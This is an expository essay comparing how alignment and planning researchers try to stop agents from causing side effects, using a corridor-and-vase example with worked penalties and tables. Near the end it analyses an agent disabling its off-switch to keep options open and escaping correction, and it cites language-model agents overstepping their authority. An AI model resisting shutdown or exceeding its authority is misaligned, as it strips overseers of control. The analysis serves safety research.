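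If the side passage is restored but the vase is removed from the robot's state, the robot knows only which cell it is in. The locked-feature robot then has nothing to lock or ask about. Its safest policy is the shortest route, which breaks the vase. For relative reachability there are now ten states, all reachable both before and after the vase breaks, so the penalty is zero and no value of $\lambda$ helps. For the fluent-preserving planner, both routes change exactly one fact, that the robot is at the start. Since the planner does not penalize steps, it may return either plan, including the one that breaks the vase.

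The robot can still learn from feedback attached to the move. The person objects to the step from the second cell to the third, and the robot records a penalty for taking that step. With a slack of 2, it then takes the side passage without knowing why. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed their slack method for this situation, where the penalty may be all an agent observes of a side effect. They point out that an agent corrected by a person may only need to observe the conditions that lead to harm, while one that must identify harm itself needs much more general knowledge.

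However, the robot has learned to associate the penalty only with a location. If somebody moves the vase into the side passage, the robot will keep avoiding the empty gap and will break the vase on the detour until somebody objects again. It also cannot apply the lesson to a vase in another corridor.

Two other methods can help, but they also rely on a person to supply the missing fact, and they require that person to do more. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* combines learning from feedback with environment shaping, in which the person moves the vase. A 2012 method by Nguyen and colleagues produces several plans and has the user pick one. A user who knows about the vase can pick the detour, even though the planner can't represent the difference.

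### Do impact penalties presuppose a good representation?

The last variant is the planning community's main objection to impact penalties. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues raise it against methods that measure deviation from a baseline, and also against attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward, which they argue don't apply directly when the representation doesn't match the environment.

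The objection is mathematically correct, as the corridor without the vase shows, but it applies to more than the alignment methods. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that constrained optimization, which Zhang and colleagues use, and policy updating, their own approach, also rely heavily on the representation. Their comparison table is not quite consistent with their text. The table says that attainable utility preservation works whether or not side effects are observable, but the text says that it needs a sufficient representation.

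Krakovna and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. They call the locked-feature method promising but say it is not general in its present form because it relies on state features. Each community has criticized the other's methods for depending on how the agent describes the world.

The two complaints concern different requirements. Relative reachability requires the state to differ after the vase breaks, but nobody has to name the vase. A camera image meets this requirement, since a broken vase looks different from a whole one. The locked-feature method requires a named feature that the robot and the user both understand, because the robot has to ask about it, and a camera image doesn't supply one. So the planning objection is strong against penalties on hand-built task models, where a designer may leave out the vase, and weaker against penalties on rich sensory data.

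Even with rich data, an agent using relative reachability would also have to know which changes are reversible. In the gridworld experiments, the agents began by assuming that no state could be reached from any other, and they updated their record of which states led to which after each move. They made random moves at first, made fewer as training went on, and stopped exploring after 9,000 episodes. An agent that learns this way has to break some vases to discover that they stay broken. Breaking them does no harm in a simulator, but a household robot can't learn this way in somebody's home.

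Schimpf and Fluri, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, present this as a dilemma for relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward. All three need a warm-up period to learn reachability or values. If the agent warms up in a simulator, what it learns may not fit the real world. If it warms up in the real world, nothing prevents side effects until it has finished. The planning methods face the same dilemma. The locked-feature robot avoids having to learn reachability only because Zhang and colleagues give it the complete model in advance, and a person who waits to see harm may object too late to save the first vase.

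### Too much detail and chaotic surroundings

Lindner and colleagues explain that giving an agent every available measurement, to avoid missing features, can fail in chaotic surroundings. Armstrong and Levinstein had noted that even a slight movement in such surroundings eventually changes countless details. Either the penalty for these changes stops the agent from acting at all, or the designer lowers it so far that it no longer prevents harm.

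The corridor can show how completely this defeats the penalty. Suppose the state now includes 1,000 readings of air movement along with the vase, and each step changes every reading from what it would have been if the robot had waited. Let the deviation measure be the share of these 1,001 facts that differ from the stepwise baseline:

| | Steps | Total deviation | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
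| Gap | 4 | $(4\times1000+1)/1001\approx 4.0$ | $6-4.0\lambda$ |
| Detour | 6 | $(6\times1000)/1001\approx 6.0$ | $4-6.0\lambda$ |

The detour is now worse on both counts. The robot goes through the gap and breaks the vase if $\lambda$ is below about 1.5 and stays at the start if it is higher, so no weight makes it take the detour. Relative reachability is a less crude measure, but it can fail in the same way if the robot can never restore the readings that waiting would have produced.

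Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for most tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If the world is highly sensitive only to atypical actions, penalizing them heavily barely impedes normal work. If it is sensitive to typical actions, the penalty prevents the agent from being useful. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because a robot with an excellent physics engine can foresee more of the disturbance that each step will cause. Making its predictions less accurate would not solve the problem, because the agent needs them to avoid harm.

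One remedy is to use coarser features. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts demand for an online shop, which does better to model broad groups of customers than every potential customer. But they warn that chaotic effects can still appear in coarse features, such as the weather in a particular place. An advanced system might also change its own features to predict better, in which case the designer would no longer control how detailed the features are.

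The corridor example suggests a third difficulty. A designer who discards fine detail has to keep the vase and drop the air readings, but both are irrelevant to the robot's task. They differ because people care about vases. Choosing features therefore requires some of the judgement about human preferences that a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose another remedy, which is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. The robot can't predict how its steps will change each air reading, so the probabilities for the readings are nearly the same whether it acts or waits, but breaking the vase raises the probability that it is broken from 0 to 1. Lindner and colleagues suggest averaging over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent, but they knew of no method that did this.

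Suppose the deviation is now the average change in probability over the 1,001 facts. The robot would then need very accurate estimates. The vase adds $1/1001$ to the gap route. If the robot wrongly estimates that a step changes the probability of each reading by $e$, the two extra steps of the detour add $2000e/1001$, so an error of 0.0005 per reading cancels the vase's contribution. Even with no error, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 2,002 to outweigh the two extra steps. The designer could give the vase more weight than an air reading, but would then have to know in advance that vases matter.

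### What the agent can't observe

So far the robot has known its state exactly. Schimpf and Fluri argue that this is impossible in almost every system people care about, apart from games such as chess. Sensors are noisy, and in a system like the weather even tiny measurement errors spoil a forecast within days. An agent still has to look ahead, because much harm appears long after the action that caused it, as in their examples of nuclear waste and debris from shot-down satellites. They conclude that even an agent with a complete set of human values could cause catastrophic side effects because it would not know the consequences of its actions.

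With that conclusion, Schimpf and Fluri accept much of the planning view. They write for alignment researchers and are concerned with far more powerful systems, but they reach the same diagnosis that planning researchers drew from the seagulls in Boston.

They judge the three main penalties differently:

- **Relative reachability** has the most trouble with missing observations, because it averages over all states of the environment. It also has to simulate inaction, and errors build up during the simulation.
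- **Attainable utility preservation** needs the same simulation to catch delayed effects. But an agent can learn a value function without observing everything, so incomplete observation may do less damage here.
- **The future-task reward** has to simulate inaction from the very start, so more errors build up.

Schimpf and Fluri say that they ran no experiments, and they overstate parts of their case. They call the simulations "impossible to compute properly", but a penalty only has to be accurate enough to rank the agent's options. In one of their examples, a vase dropped from a skyscraper breaks a few seconds later. A very simple model can predict that the vase will break, even though no model could predict where each fragment will land.

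Their more favorable view of attainable utility preservation also has a limit. In the corridor, when the state leaves out the vase, an auxiliary reward for standing in a particular cell has the same value whether or not the vase is broken. The agent could learn that something had gone wrong only if an auxiliary reward depended on the vase. A person or sensor would then have to detect the vase and adjust the reward, which would be a form of feedback.

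Partial observation also complicates feedback, a problem Saisubramanian and colleagues list as open. An agent that can't observe its state exactly works with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. When a person objects, the agent has to attach the objection to a belief, and the same belief may receive both approval and disapproval. Suppose the corridor is dark and the vase is in the gap on three days out of ten. The person objects on those three days and approves on the other seven, but every day looks the same to the robot. If the robot avoids the gap after any objection, it takes a needless detour on seven days, and if it follows the majority, it breaks the vase on the other three. More feedback won't resolve this because the robot still can't tell the days apart, though lighting the corridor might help.

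### Learned models in symbolic planning

In symbolic planning, designers have usually written the model and the goal together, so the goal mentions whatever in the model they want changed or preserved. In a workshop position paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that this match between goal and model will weaken as planners start to use models learned from data. They define a side effect as a change in the real world, not merely in the model, because a faulty model may fail to predict one.

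The paper describes six situations in which somebody might give a planner an incomplete goal. The right-hand column below shows whether the fluent-preserving planner would help in each.

| What goes wrong | Would counting changed facts help? |
|---|---|
| The designer doesn't foresee that the side effect could happen | Yes, if the model includes it |
| The designer misunderstands a learned fact, such as how small an object must be to count as "small" | Only partly, since the goal itself may be wrong |
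| The designer doesn't know which facts the model contains, and so can't state the whole goal | Yes |
| The model has no fact that represents the side effect | No |
| The model wrongly implies that the side effect can't happen | No |
| An untrained user expects the planner to have common sense, for example about not injuring people | Yes, if the model represents the harm |

Writing a model by hand makes the first three mistakes less likely, because the designer has to think about that part of the world and choose the terms. Klassen and colleagues expect the last mistake to become more common if learned models make planning available to more people, or if software generates goals from ordinary language. People who give instructions in ordinary language may expect the planner to interpret those instructions as another person would.

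According to the same paper, a general-purpose learned model might have a very large vocabulary, with facts about vases, carpets and oil that no designer of a delivery task would have written down. A planner could then recognize side effects that its user never considered. The model would include the vase missing from the earlier variant, but only if it learns more of an action's effects than those relevant to a particular goal. Klassen and colleagues state this condition for software that derives its vocabulary from images or other raw data. A program that keeps only what helps the task will leave out the vase, just as a human designer might.

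A large vocabulary also makes counting changes less reliable. Suppose a learned model of the corridor includes two more facts, whether a carpet has tracks on it and whether a light is on, and the detour changes both. The detour now changes three facts and the gap route changes two, so the fluent-preserving planner takes the gap route and breaks the vase. The air readings caused the same problem for the impact penalty. As the vocabulary grows, a planner needs more help to tell which changes matter. Klassen and colleagues suggest that this help could come from other agents' possible goals, which software might learn from data, from stores of general knowledge about preferences and social norms, and from asking people.

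They also propose that a robot carrying out a plan should check for side effects as well as whether it can still reach its goal. This could help in the fifth situation, where the model is wrong. A robot whose model implied that the vase was safe might stop when it saw the vase wobble. It would need sensors that detect the vase and a way to connect their readings to the facts in its model.

No experiment supports the paper's main prediction. Klassen and colleagues had tested their planners on hand-built problems, such as the truck domain, that included the relevant facts. Standard problems from the International Planning Competition can't test the prediction either, because they assume that the states and goals are complete. The paper calls for safety benchmarks in symbolic planning like those that exist for reinforcement learning.

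### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Existing comparisons don't separate the effects of a poor representation from those of a poor penalty. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents states that included everything relevant, and Saisubramanian and colleagues tested only an altered version of relative reachability.

A better experiment would use one set of simulated homes and vary only what the agents know. Every method would run with four representations: the simulator's full list of facts, a list of only the facts the task needs, the full list with thousands of volatile readings added, and features learned from camera images without labels for fragile objects. Each method would receive the same number of human answers, including any its designer used to set the slack or $\lambda$. The designers would set the slack and $\lambda$ in some homes and test the agents in others. Each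 method would be scored using a complete record of the damage, hidden from the agents and their designers until the end.

If the survey's objection is right, impact penalties with the task-only list will do no better than having no penalty, while feedback attached to moves will keep much of its benefit. The objection would be weaker if the penalties still prevented a fair amount of damage. That could happen because harm to an object missing from the list often disturbs something the agent does represent, as when broken glass blocks a path. The success of random auxiliary rewards in the gridworld experiments gives some reason to expect this overlap, though those agents could observe everything in their grids.

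Lindner and colleagues' argument implies that no value of $\lambda$ will produce an agent that is both active and harmless. The volatile readings would test this. Repeating the test with the true transition probabilities would show how much of the damage comes from wrong predictions, as with the seagulls, and how much remains when the agent predicts correctly.

For real systems, the learned features matter most. If they distinguish a broken vase from a whole one, the planning community's objection applies mainly to narrow, hand-built models. If they don't, a richer model won't fix impact penalties or give symbolic planners the vocabulary that Klassen and colleagues hope for.

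## How much people should be asked

A robot that represents every object in a house still doesn't know which changes its owner would mind. The methods for avoiding side effects differ widely in how much they ask of people to fill that gap:

| What people provide | Method | What it demands of them |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Locked features | Attention before the robot acts |
| Corrections | Learned penalties | Watching the robot and stopping it |
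| Changes to the surroundings | Environment shaping | Studying sample runs, then moving or covering things |
| A reward function, treated as evidence | Inverse reward design | Writing a reward function, which the designer does anyway |
| A home they have already arranged | Preferences inferred from the initial state | Nothing new |
| Nothing | Impact penalties, fluent-preserving plans | Nothing from the user, though a designer may have to set a weight |

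*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats several of these kinds of information as choices. A person who praises or scolds a robot chooses between +1 and −1. A person who has lived in a house has, in effect, chosen its present state from all the states it could be in. Either way, the robot can work out which reward functions would make that choice sensible.

The order in the table does not separate the two communities. Alignment researchers developed both indirect methods. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers what a designer wants from the reward function she wrote, while *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah and colleagues) infers it from the state in which a robot finds a room. Hadfield-Menell also helped develop attainable utility preservation, which uses no information from people. In planning research, the fluent-preserving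 planner of Klassen and colleagues uses none either. They describe leaving the world as close as possible to how it was as a conservative stance for an agent without definitive information about what others want.

### Telling good changes from bad

The best argument for asking is that the size of a change doesn't reveal whether anybody wants it. Lindner and colleagues, who are sympathetic to impact penalties, concede this point. A robot that slightly alters the weather by moving around does nothing that matters, while one that sets off a hurricane does, and a measure of deviation has to tell the two apart. They write the more flexible measures in a common form:

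$$d(s,s')=\sum_x w_x\, f\bigl(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\bigr)$$

Each $V_x$ is the value of a state by some standard, $w_x$ is that standard's weight, and $f$ turns a difference in value into a penalty. If $f$ treats gains and losses differently, the sum could distinguish improvements from damage, but Lindner and colleagues call the choice of standards an open problem.

Suppose two identical flats each have a vase in the robot's way. In one, the vase is an heirloom, and in the other, its owner is about to throw it out. A penalty that depends only on the possible states of the room and how actions change them is the same in both flats. The robot then behaves the same way in both, which can't be best for both owners.

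A defender of impact penalties can reply that a needless detour wastes only a few seconds, whereas the heirloom can't be replaced, so the robot should be careful in both flats. I think this reply works for the vase, but it depends on caution having little downside. It is much weaker when the desired outcome requires a change, as with the chemical plant that could capture carbon dioxide at no cost.

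### A reward function treated as evidence

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and may drive into it if it takes her reward function literally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should treat the function as evidence of what Alice wants and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for. They compare this to ordinary conversation, where a listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

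Their central assumption is that a designer tends to choose a reward function that produces good behavior, by her true standards, in the training environment. They write it as

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights Alice wrote down, $w^*$ is the list she would have written if she had thought of everything, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. $\xi$ is a run of the robot, and $\phi(\xi)$ records the features the robot encounters during that run, such as the number of grass cells. $\beta$ measures how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine this formula with its prior beliefs and get a probability for each possible $w^*$.

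No run in the training environment touches lava, so the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. Alice's choice is therefore equally consistent with a reward function that penalizes touching lava and one that ignores it, which leaves the robot uncertain about how she feels about lava.

Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each dirt cell costs 1, and the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 for lava equally likely. A short route crosses two dirt cells and one lava cell, and a long route crosses five dirt cells. On average the short route costs 2 and the long one 5, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward drives into the lava. In the worst case the short route costs 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case at every step:

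$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{t}\min_{w\in W}w^\top\phi(s_t)$$

where $W$ is a sample of the reward functions that the robot still considers possible.

This rule needs a point of comparison, because adding the same constant to the features of every option can change which option has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three: the robot's starting state, the average features of runs in the training environment, and the other routes available. When the point of comparison is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The training average worked best in their preliminary test, which they attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps. Choosing a baseline is therefore a difficulty for inverse reward design, as it is for impact penalties.

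In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot could recognize each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder test, it received only 50 numbers describing each cell, with no label for lava. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a simple weighted sum of those numbers. When a program first classified every cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, partly because the program sometimes classified lava as the target. A robot can thus avoid something nobody named, but only if its sensors register the difference and no earlier processing removes it.

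The method helps much less with something Alice overlooked during testing. If the training room had contained a vase, and the robot had broken it without Alice changing the reward function, that would count in the formula as evidence that she didn't mind. The robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold as well as lava.

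They also note that the method is slow, because the robot has to solve planning problems during inference, and that it requires the true reward to be close to a weighted sum of the features. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that changing the reward function of a deployed system requires extensive new testing. They consider the method better suited to dangerous side effects, which justify suspending the system, than to the milder ones they study.

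Two later papers change what the designer has to provide. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments instead of one that works in all of them, and the robot combines them as evidence of what the designer intends. This reduces the designer's burden and led to better performance overall. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the original method by using the robot's remaining uncertainty to choose follow-up questions for the designer, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recommended.

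### A home that people have already arranged

Shah and colleagues observe that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, somebody has probably been taking care not to break it.

The robot imagines the ways in which Alice, now the resident, could have acted over the previous $T$ steps to leave the room in its present state $s_0$. It then looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make this state most probable:

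$$\theta_{\text{Alice}}=\arg\max_\theta\;\ln\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

Shah and colleagues assume that Alice usually picks the better action when it is much better than the alternatives and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. The robot adds the inferred weights to those of the task it was given, $\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$, where $\lambda$ now sets the importance of the task.

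An intact vase can be evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose half of the shortest routes across a room run through the vase, and Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she chose among these routes at random, the vase would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If she cares about the vase, its survival would be likely. A carpet that doesn't show footprints provides no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she walked on it.

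Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in a set of small grids:

| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for any change in features | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
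| Put a battery in the train when the reward mentions the train | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
| Put a battery in the train when the reward doesn't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Spare a vase that Alice had no reason to go near | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the train test, the agent with a penalty for any change immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The apple and battery tests are stronger evidence that agents need information about what people want, because an agent could not pass them through caution alone. In the battery test, the robot had to use up a battery, which an impact penalty discourages. It inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to keep running.

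The last test shows a limitation of the method. Alice's shortest route didn't pass the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. Surprisingly, the robot spared the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase.

What the robot learns also depends on how long it assumes Alice has been there. If it assumes only a step or two, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still infers what to leave alone but gets worse at inferring tasks. For example, two apples in a basket after 100 steps suggest that Alice doesn't care much for apples.

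These were proof-of-concept tests, and Shah and colleagues call some of the method's assumptions unrealistic. The robot knew exactly how the world works, it used features written by hand, and the grids were small enough to list every state. In a real home, it would have to learn how the world works while acting in it. The inferred preferences also tend to favor the present state of the room, which conflicts with any task that requires change. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask Alice about such conflicts instead of adding the two sets of weights.

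The method also misses preferences that people did nothing to satisfy, such as their preference for an atmosphere that contains oxygen. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

### What feedback costs

Each form of direct feedback burdens people in a different way. Saisubramanian and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to expect a person to state the exact penalty for a randomly chosen action. Approving or rejecting an action is easier, but people may find it hard to judge a single action without seeing what the robot is doing overall. Corrections require someone to watch the robot constantly, which may be impractical.

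Feedback also gives a distorted picture of what people want. After a correction, for example, the robot penalizes even harmless alternatives to the action the person named. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* calls it naive to take reward and punishment literally, and the same criticism applies to a robot that records each objection as a fixed penalty. Treating the objection as evidence of what the person wants would be better, but this requires a model of how people give feedback, which could also be wrong.

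Timing matters more than either of these, because a correction may come after the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed their learning method for mild, immediate side effects, where a first mistake is tolerable. If the first mistake is fatal or irreversible, the robot has to ask in advance or rely on a restraint that works without feedback. Exploring in a simulator avoids real damage and doesn't require a person to answer during training, but somebody has to build a simulator that includes the penalties.

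Whether people would accept these burdens is partly an empirical question. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports a survey for which the researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The recruits were first given a questionnaire about their English and familiarity with AI. The survey then described a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes or brakes hard at stop signs.

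About 77% of participants were willing to tolerate the household robot's side effect. About 74% were willing to change their surroundings to prevent it, by putting up a protective sheet, and 92.5% were willing to make a change for the car. Average tolerance was similar for the robot and the car, so the difference in willingness may depend more on the changes themselves than on how much people minded the side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues also cite a separate human-subjects study by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021) as evidence that users are generally willing to make minor changes.

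These results support environment shaping for mild side effects, with some reservations. Participants said what they would do about imagined machines, and saying they would cover a wall is easier than covering one every week. About a quarter would not put up the sheet, so a manufacturer couldn't rely on users to do so. Because the side effects fell on the machine's own user, the survey gives little indication of what a splashed pedestrian would tolerate.

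It may also matter who answers the robot's questions. A company could have its own staff supervise robots remotely so that owners don't have to. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) describes a survey in which people rated four kinds of household robot: fully autonomous, programmed by the user, controlled remotely by a third party, and fully controlled by the user. They also ranked the robots for household situations with different levels of risk. Their sense of control depended strongly on whether a third party was involved and on trust. The survey wasn't about side effects, but it suggests that hiring somebody else to answer could save owners time but reduce their sense of control.

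### When a question is worth the interruption

The corridor with a vase in the gap can show how much a question is worth. The detour adds two steps to the robot's route. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the owner would mind losing the vase, and that the loss would then be as bad as 10 wasted steps. Without asking, the robot does best to take the detour, because breaking the vase would be as bad as 5 wasted steps on average. If it asks, it needs the detour only half the time, so it wastes one step on average instead of two. The question is worth asking only if it bothers the owner less than one wasted step would.

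Now suppose the side passage is bricked up. The robot can give up its task, which costs 6, or break the vase at an average cost of 5. If it asks first, it gives up only when the owner minds, at an average cost of 3:

| | Best cost without asking | Average cost after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour available, vase worth 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour available, vase worth 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
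| No detour, vase worth 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| No detour, vase worth 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

If a robot can easily go around a vase, asking whether it may break the vase is no more useful when the vase is more precious, because a careful robot would go around it anyway. Asking is most useful when caution would greatly hinder the task. This supports the suggestion by Lindner and colleagues that a high impact penalty should prompt a request for feedback, which they expect to help particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task. If the robot can easily avoid the penalty, it has no reason to ask, even when the penalty is high.

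The calculation assumes that the robot knows how likely the owner is to mind and how much. Inverse reward design and the state of the home could provide rough estimates of both, which is probably their best practical use. If a vase is intact in a busy room, the robot may be able to infer that the owner cares about it without asking. The robot would still have reason to ask about a vase in a corner that nobody visits.

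Agents based on language models can ask questions in ordinary words, so they don't need a list of features agreed in advance, but they still have to recognize when to ask. The agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* frequently overstepped their authority when a request was ambiguous, and a short question can often resolve such ambiguity. But if an agent requested permission for every edit to a file, its user would soon start approving without reading, and the approvals would then provide little protection.

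## How capable and dangerous the agent is assumed to be

Asking a person about a vase helps only if the robot waits for the answer and obeys it. Planning researchers can usually assume that it will, but many alignment researchers consider an agent that might resist correction and whose first serious mistake might be impossible to repair. These assumptions explain much of how each community designs its methods.

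### How bad the first mistake can be

In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues grade side effects from mild to safety-critical. A side effect is safety-critical if the developer has to take the system out of service to deal with it. For example, if a self-driving car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals, the designers would have to redesign the car's model and evaluate it extensively before putting the car back on the road. A car that splashes pedestrians could stay in service while it learns to slow down. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are like the splashing, serious enough to need attention but not to justify suspending the service.

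The survey concentrates on side effects that are not catastrophic, on the grounds that AI systems are generally "carefully designed and tested for" catastrophic failures "before deployment". This is more plausible for a car, which does one job under close scrutiny, than for a system that attempts whatever its user types. Even a product with one simple job can injure somebody in a way its designers did not foresee, as in the survey's example of a vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair.

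Schimpf and Fluri begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. They argue that an AGI must at some point act in the real world for the first time, and that no development environment can fully prepare it because each leaves something out. Even a simple task can go badly wrong. For example, a robot sent for coffee could trample a small child in its way. They conclude that a method for avoiding side effects must work fully the first time the system acts in the real world. Developers normally improve machine-learning systems through repeated correction, but Schimpf and Fluri doubt that this would be safe with an AGI.

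One objection is that developers could release weaker versions first. Schimpf and Fluri reply that a weaker version able to take the same actions could cause the same trouble, while a version with fewer available actions would leave the full system untested. Some first contact is therefore unavoidable, but how dangerous it is can vary. If each version adds only a few new abilities, the new harm it can do may be limited too.

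They also require that the method allow some high-impact actions, because people might need a well-aligned AI to protect them from a badly aligned one. None of the three main impact measures distinguishes good high-impact actions from bad ones. Allowing some high-impact actions makes their first requirement much harder to meet, because the method then has to identify the good ones on the first attempt.

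In their 2022 paper on the delayed specification game, Turner and colleagues also worry that a human-level AI would have a huge range of unintended side effects on humanity. But their experiments involved crates and corridors, so the results provide no more direct evidence about such a system than the planning community's box-pushing tests do.

### Task first or restraint first

The slack method minimizes harm only among plans that perform the task well enough. The opposite order sets a limit $\epsilon$ on harm and looks for the best task performance within it:

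$$\max_\pi V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad N(\pi)\le\epsilon$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the task value of plan $\pi$ and $N(\pi)$ its expected harm.

Suppose a child is asleep in the gap where the vase stood. If the slack is too small for the detour, a robot that puts its task first will drive into the child. Saisubramanian and colleagues recognize this problem and say their method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm. A robot that puts restraint first would take the detour anyway, or stay still if there isn't one.

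*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* explicitly reverses the order of the slack method. It first limits harm to the people affected, then uses an objective to choose among the remaining options. Its method includes a veto over unacceptable actions, which safety researchers call shielding.

If avoiding side effects takes priority over the task, an agent can do nothing useful when every useful action carries some risk. A car allowed no risk of hitting anyone, for example, has to stay parked, so someone must decide how much risk, $\epsilon$, to allow. For minor side effects such as splashed pedestrians or a dirty rug, putting the task first is reasonable, and it spares the designer from setting an absolute limit for each one.

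An impact penalty falls between the two orders because it lets the agent trade harm against task value. It acts like a strict ban only if its weight is large enough. Let $B$ be the most that any harmful plan can gain over the best harmless one, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest extra penalty that a harmful plan incurs. The agent will avoid all harmful plans if

$$\lambda>\frac{B}{\kappa}$$

In the corridor with the vase, the direct route is worth 6 and the detour 4, so $B$ is 2. Relative reachability gives $\kappa=\tfrac12$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 4, the threshold found earlier. If a more capable robot found a plan that broke the vase but was worth 100, $B$ would be 96 and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 192. A designer who sets $\lambda$ by watching a weak agent is assuming that a stronger one won't find a much more rewarding way to do harm.

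### Agents that could resist correction

A planning agent that learns from corrections usually doesn't model the person's ability to intervene, so it cannot plan to prevent the correction. An agent with a richer model might predict that people will stop it, and could then plan to prevent this if its objective gave it a reason to.

An objective that rewards keeping options open can provide such a reason. Suppose a robot has one chance to disable its off-switch. The tasks it might receive later are worth 10 if it is certain to stay on, but 7 if there is a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off. In the delayed specification game, the agent gives weight $p$ to its ability to serve whatever objective people eventually reveal. With $p=0.1$, disabling the switch would earn it an extra 0.3 at every step.

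Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might prevent correction in this way. They also point out that it could wander so far off that people could no longer easily reach it, and so become uncorrectable without resisting correction.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes the robot's gain of 3 as an impact, provided the agent predicts the shutdown correctly. The experiments in the 2022 paper give little guidance on how best to treat such gains. In an additional test, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the AUP penalty, which penalized the agent for gaining ability and rewarded it for losing ability. This agent behaved exactly like the ordinary AUP agent in both grids, neither of which had an off-switch.

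*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the agent's goal instead of adding a penalty. A goal is corrigible if an agent pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. The paper proves that a broad class of goals, all those that assign no value to their own survival, can be made corrigible. This would address resistance to correction more directly than AUP does, but developers would still have to build an agent that pursues the new goal.

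Turner and colleagues illustrate the same gap in their own work with an AI that should make a few paperclips and then stop. Whatever in the system led it to make the first few might become active again and lead it to make more. Turner has argued that reward is better understood as strengthening the internal processes that led to it than as a goal the agent adopts. If so, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward during training discourages high-impact behavior in the training situations, but may not make the agent averse to impact in general.

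This is less of a problem for planners. A planner computes its plan directly from the penalized objective, so the penalty affects every plan it considers. It can still fail because its model is wrong, but it doesn't depend on training to give it the right motive.

### Why better prediction can lead to inaction

Greater capability can also make an impact penalty too restrictive, because in a chaotic environment an agent with better foresight expects a larger penalty for taking any action. Lindner and colleagues call this the inaction incentive.

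Suppose the two routes in the corridor, worth 6 and 4, now cause the same amount of incidental disturbance. Let $m$ be the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, for the disturbance the robot can foresee, and let breaking the vase add 1. After the penalty, the direct route is worth $6-\lambda(m+1)$, the detour $4-\lambda m$, and staying put 0. The robot prefers the detour to the direct route if $\lambda$ is above 2, and to staying put if $\lambda$ is below $4/m$.

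| Incidental disturbance foreseen ($m$) | Weights at which the robot takes the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Between 2 and 40 |
| 1 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 1.6 | Between 2 and 2.5 |
| 2 or more | None |

Only the robot's foresight improves from row to row; the vase and both routes stay the same. If a designer chose $\lambda=3$ for a robot with $m=1$, upgrading the robot to $m=1.6$ would make it stop working. With $m=2$, the robot stays put at $\lambda=2.1$ and breaks the vase at $\lambda=1.9$. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this danger in slowly lowering the weight.

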